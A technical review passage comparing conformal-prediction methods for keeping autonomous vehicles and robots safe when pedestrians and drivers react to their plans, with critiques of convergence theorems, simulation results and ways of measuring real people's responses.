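Binny and Dixit's algorithm repeatedly runs the vehicle with the current margins, records the interactions, computes new conformal margins and moves most of the way towards them. It stops when the margins barely change. In the convergence theorem, the constant L_MPC limits how far the distribution of everyone's trajectories moves when the margin changes, and L_CP limits how far the conformal margin moves when that distribution changes. If their product is below 1, the loop is a contraction and the margins converge to a fixed point. The safety guarantee holds at that fixed point but does not cover the updates before it.

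Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but this doesn't hold for the distance they use, the average distance that probability has to move. Suppose prediction errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 m, and every error between 94 and 96 cm rises to 96 cm. The average movement over all errors is 0.02 cm, but the 95% quantile moves by 1 cm, fifty times as far. Smaller changes of the same kind give even larger ratios, so no finite constant covers all distributions. The theorem could instead assume that the whole loop from margin to margin is a contraction, as in the toy example.

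The experiments use simulated vehicles that cross a circle towards goals on roughly the opposite side. With two vehicles, only one uses conformal margins, and its prediction sets may miss at most 15% of the time. With three, all use them, and the limit is 10%. A run succeeds if the vehicle reaches its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collide. Each row covers 200 test runs.

| Vehicles | Margins | Collisions | Misses | Success |
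|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 43% | – | 57% |
| 2 | Calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Iterated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Iterated, predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97% |
| 3 | None | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| 3 | Calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Iterated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Iterated, predictor retrained | 0% | 7.1% | 97% |

Calibrating once was far too cautious with two vehicles, sometimes causing deadlock, and far too optimistic with three. An engineer therefore can't assume the shift will be in the safe direction. Retraining the predictor at every update gave the best results, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

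The iterations also show why a guarantee at the fixed point is limited. With two vehicles, the second update produced 16.6% misses, above the limit, and collisions in 6.5% of runs. With three vehicles and a fixed predictor, the algorithm stopped after four updates, but when Binny and Dixit let it continue, the margins began to change again. They conclude that this fixed point is unstable. The swings were larger when the algorithm moved further towards each new margin, which suggests a steep negative slope like the one in the last toy example. Moving only halfway would change the slope in that example from −1.2 to −0.1, and the loop would settle. The loop with slope +1.2 would still not settle, because moving halfway would only reduce its slope to 1.1.

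### A guarantee at every update

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) limits the size of each policy update so that the guarantee holds throughout. It assumes that if none of the vehicle's control inputs changes by more than Δ, a person's path moves by at most β_T Δ, where β_T depends on the horizon T. The prediction error then also grows by at most β_T Δ, so a new margin is large enough if it covers the measured requirement plus β_T Δ. The idea comes from adversarially robust conformal prediction, which enlarges prediction sets to allow for the worst change within a known limit.

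The new plan depends on the new margin, so the method needs another constant, L_U, which limits how much the plan changes per metre of margin. Let κ = β_T L_U. If κ is below 1, the smallest margin that is certain to be enough is

- (q′ + κq)/(1 + κ) if the measured requirement q′ is at most the current margin q;
- (q′ − κq)/(1 − κ) if it is larger.

Suppose that when a vehicle keeps a margin of q metres, people require a margin of q′ = 1.5 − 0.5q. A vehicle that starts with 2 m measures a requirement of 0.5 m. If the engineer then sets the margin to 0.5 m, the vehicle drives closer, people react more, and the requirement rises to 1.25 m. With κ = 0.5, the rule sets the margin to 1 m, which is exactly what people then require.

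The theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data, that the next plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the first margin is already safe and the planner finds a plan. This confidence applies to each update separately, so an engineer must divide δ among the updates to get the same confidence for the whole series. The theorem covers only plans that fix every control input in advance, although the 2026 follow-up extends the approach to feedback controllers. Convergence to a fixed point requires κ below 1/3, because in the worst case each update multiplies the remaining distance by 2κ/(1 − κ).

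An engineer can run Binny and Dixit's 2025 algorithm without knowing the values of its constants, but cannot tell whether it will converge without them. The 2025 method from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues offers protection from the first update, but only if the engineer can put a number on how strongly people react.

The first simulation has a car and a pedestrian who backs away as the car comes near. By design, the predictor ignores this reaction. With 1,000 runs per update and a coverage target of 90%, the robust margin shrank to about 0.78 m without losing coverage. When the margin was recalibrated without the allowance for people's reactions, coverage fell almost to zero in the early updates and recovered later. Many of these misses were probably harmless, because the pedestrian left the predicted path by moving away from the car.

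The formula for β_T compounds the pedestrian's sensitivity at every step, which makes β_T far too large to use in this simulation. Even if the car and pedestrian always stay at least 0.8 m apart, β_T comes to about 190 over the 50 steps, so a change of 1 cm/s in the car's velocity could in theory move the pedestrian by 1.9 m. To add a metre of clearance within five seconds, the car has to change its velocity by at least 0.2 m/s at some step. That makes κ at least 38, but the rule requires it to be less than 1. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be much too conservative and suggest estimating the constants from data. They don't report the κ they used for the pedestrian.

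In their second simulation, a quadcopter flies among five others with κ set to 0.6, which is too high for the convergence theorem. The margin still shrank from 8 m to 3.8 m after one update and to about 1 m after five. This is expected, because the worst-case factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75, when margins only shrink. All the methods compared were safe in every run, so the experiment shows a gain in performance but not in safety. The margin is the largest of five separate 90% bounds, one per quadcopter. It ensures 90% coverage for each quadcopter individually, though the paper presents it as covering all five simultaneously. If their misses never coincide, all five are inside their sets only half the time.

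### Requirements for a whole mission

One way to avoid this problem is to combine the errors before calibrating. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) does this for teams of robots whose errors can depend on one another. An engineer sets how many robots may exceed their margin during a mission. If one robot in a team of five may exceed its margin, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of the five errors, and if none may, the score is the largest error. Each mission supplies one score for each class of robot, however many robots took part.

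Their update rule also adds an allowance for the effect of changing the margins, and they prove that each class of robot has the chosen coverage after every update. If no new margin satisfies the rule, the team returns to an initial margin, which the engineer must already know is safe. The guarantee for an individual robot is weaker. If missions succeed with probability 0.9 and one robot in five may fail, a randomly chosen robot is within its margin with probability at least 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. For five pedestrians, an engineer would have to allow no failures.

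In one simulation, where six drones share a load, Cherenson and Panagou derive the sensitivity constants from the equations of motion. The constants are 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones, and every measured sensitivity was lower. The target was to cover 90% of missions, and the final margins covered 99.9% and 96.1%.

In another simulation, ground robots drive and drones fly in formation around obstacles. Leaving out the allowance reduced coverage below the target and caused more collisions after the first update. The constants were 9.4 and 10.3, and the paper gives no derivation for them. Such large values make the method slow. For a single class with a constant of 9.4, a margin can shrink by at most 1/10.4 of the remaining gap at each update, so more than a third of the gap would be left after ten updates.

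### Shift that the controller did not cause

The proof of robust conformal prediction depends on the size of a shift, whatever its cause. Rahaman and colleagues generate calibration data for the current conditions and then enlarge the prediction sets. They tested this method on ten versions of a two-lane corridor, which differed mainly in how far sideways two other agents moved. The planner estimated the current version from the agents' sideways speed during a short initial period. A diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples, then generated prediction errors for that version. The model had trained on five of the versions, and four of the other five lay between those, so the test mostly measured interpolation.

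When the controller planned only once, at the start, margins from the original data often led to safety violations, and margins from generated data alone led to some. With the enlarged sets, coverage reached the 90% target in all ten versions and safety was nearly perfect. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when the sets had lost their coverage. The whole computation took less than half a second per step, compared with 42 milliseconds for planning alone.

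The method requires an upper bound on the distance between generated and real errors. Rahaman and colleagues estimate this bound from data collected in the new conditions or in the most similar known ones. If people react to the vehicle, those data reflect their reactions to earlier plans, so the bound may be too small for the next plan. The paper leaves this case to future work.

### Margins that adapt while driving

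Adaptive conformal prediction needs no limit on the shift. Gibbs and Candès introduced the standard version in 2021. A simple variant adjusts the margin directly. For a target of 5% misses, it widens the margin by 0.95η after each miss and narrows it by 0.05η after each success, where η is a chosen step size. After n steps, the total change in the margin is η times the number of misses, minus 0.05ηn. If the margin never moves more than 6 m from its starting value and η is 1 m, the share of misses over 1,000 steps is within 0.6 percentage points of 5%. This holds however people behave, including when they react to the vehicle.

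The result limits only the average miss rate. Over 1,000 steps it allows 50 misses, and all 50 could happen during the one encounter in which a child runs out. A bound for each run would limit the probability of any miss during such an encounter. The rule also makes misses inevitable, because while people behave predictably it keeps narrowing the margin until one of them steps outside it. The margin may therefore be at its smallest just before something unusual happens.

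The argument also assumes that the margin stays within some range, so some margin must be wide enough. In the toy loop with slope 1.2, no margin is wide enough, so the vehicle would keep widening its margin until the planner had no feasible plan.

A planner can also learn to choose its margin based on the current situation. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) reports that its robot fell slightly short of its 99% safety target because the network that estimates the margin makes errors.

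### Planning for the response

Unlike all these methods, which treat people's reactions as a disturbance, game theory includes them in the model. Sadigh describes a driver and a robot as two players who each maximise a reward, with the driver's reward function learned from demonstrations. Solving the full game is intractable, and people don't usually play equilibrium strategies, so Sadigh simplifies the game. The robot predicts the driver's best response u_H(u_R) to each plan u_R it considers, then chooses the plan with the best outcome given that response. It replans at every step.

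A robot can influence people deliberately. An autonomous car can edge towards the next lane so that the driver there slows down and makes room. It can also make a small move to test whether a driver is paying attention, since a distracted driver may not react. In Sadigh's user studies, the robot's actions affected what drivers did, and active tests identified their driving style significantly more accurately than passive observation.

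If the model of how people respond were exactly right, it would already predict their behaviour under a new plan, so the plan would cause no unexpected shift. A learned reward function is never exactly right, and planning can make its errors more dangerous, because a robot that searches for the plan with the best predicted response will tend to find plans for which the model overestimates how readily people yield. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) notes that policies adapted to cooperative pedestrians may collide with people who don't make way, while policies trained on pedestrians who never react can be too cautious. Its method estimates which people are likely to respond and uses the estimates to adjust a conservative policy.

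An engineer could combine the approaches by centring a conformal set on the game-theoretic prediction. The margin would then have to cover only the prediction errors, which should change less from one plan to the next than the person's response does. The calibration would still have to allow for that change in the errors.

### Measuring the response of real people

The four papers on conformal prediction under shift test their methods on simulated agents, which makes sensitivity much easier to measure. A researcher can run the same encounter twice with identical random numbers, change only the vehicle's plan, and compare the paths. Cherenson and Panagou check their constants this way. A real pedestrian crosses only once in a given situation, so nobody can observe what the same person would have done in front of a different vehicle.

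Comparing different people instead can produce absurd values. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest taking the largest slope between sampled plans. If two pedestrians' paths differ by 1 m and the vehicle's margins in the two encounters differ by 10 cm, the slope is 10, even if neither pedestrian reacted to the vehicle.

A randomised trial could measure the average effect. Vehicles would use one of two margins at random, and the engineer would estimate the slope of the toy loop directly by comparing the 95% quantiles of prediction error. Suppose that near the quantile, each extra 10 cm of margin covers another 2% of people. With margins 20 cm apart and 1,000 independent encounters for each, the 95% interval for the slope is about ±0.48, too wide to distinguish a slope of 0.6 from a slope of 1. Narrowing it to ±0.1 takes about 23,000 encounters for each margin. Margins 1 m apart would need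 only about 1,000 each for the same precision, but the slope could be much steeper in part of that range than the average shows.

People's decisions are also often abrupt. Someone who would have waited may cross if the vehicle is slightly slower, which changes their path by metres. No moderate β_T can describe such a person. The share of people who change their minds may still be small, and is more useful to measure. If an update changes the behaviour of at most 2% of people, coverage falls by at most two percentage points, however far those people move.

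Even a large trial measures reactions at one place over a limited time. *Learning When to Adapt* notes that responses differ between people, places and times. Pedestrians who meet a cautious delivery vehicle every day may take months to learn that it always stops, so a two-week trial would record how they behaved before they learned it.
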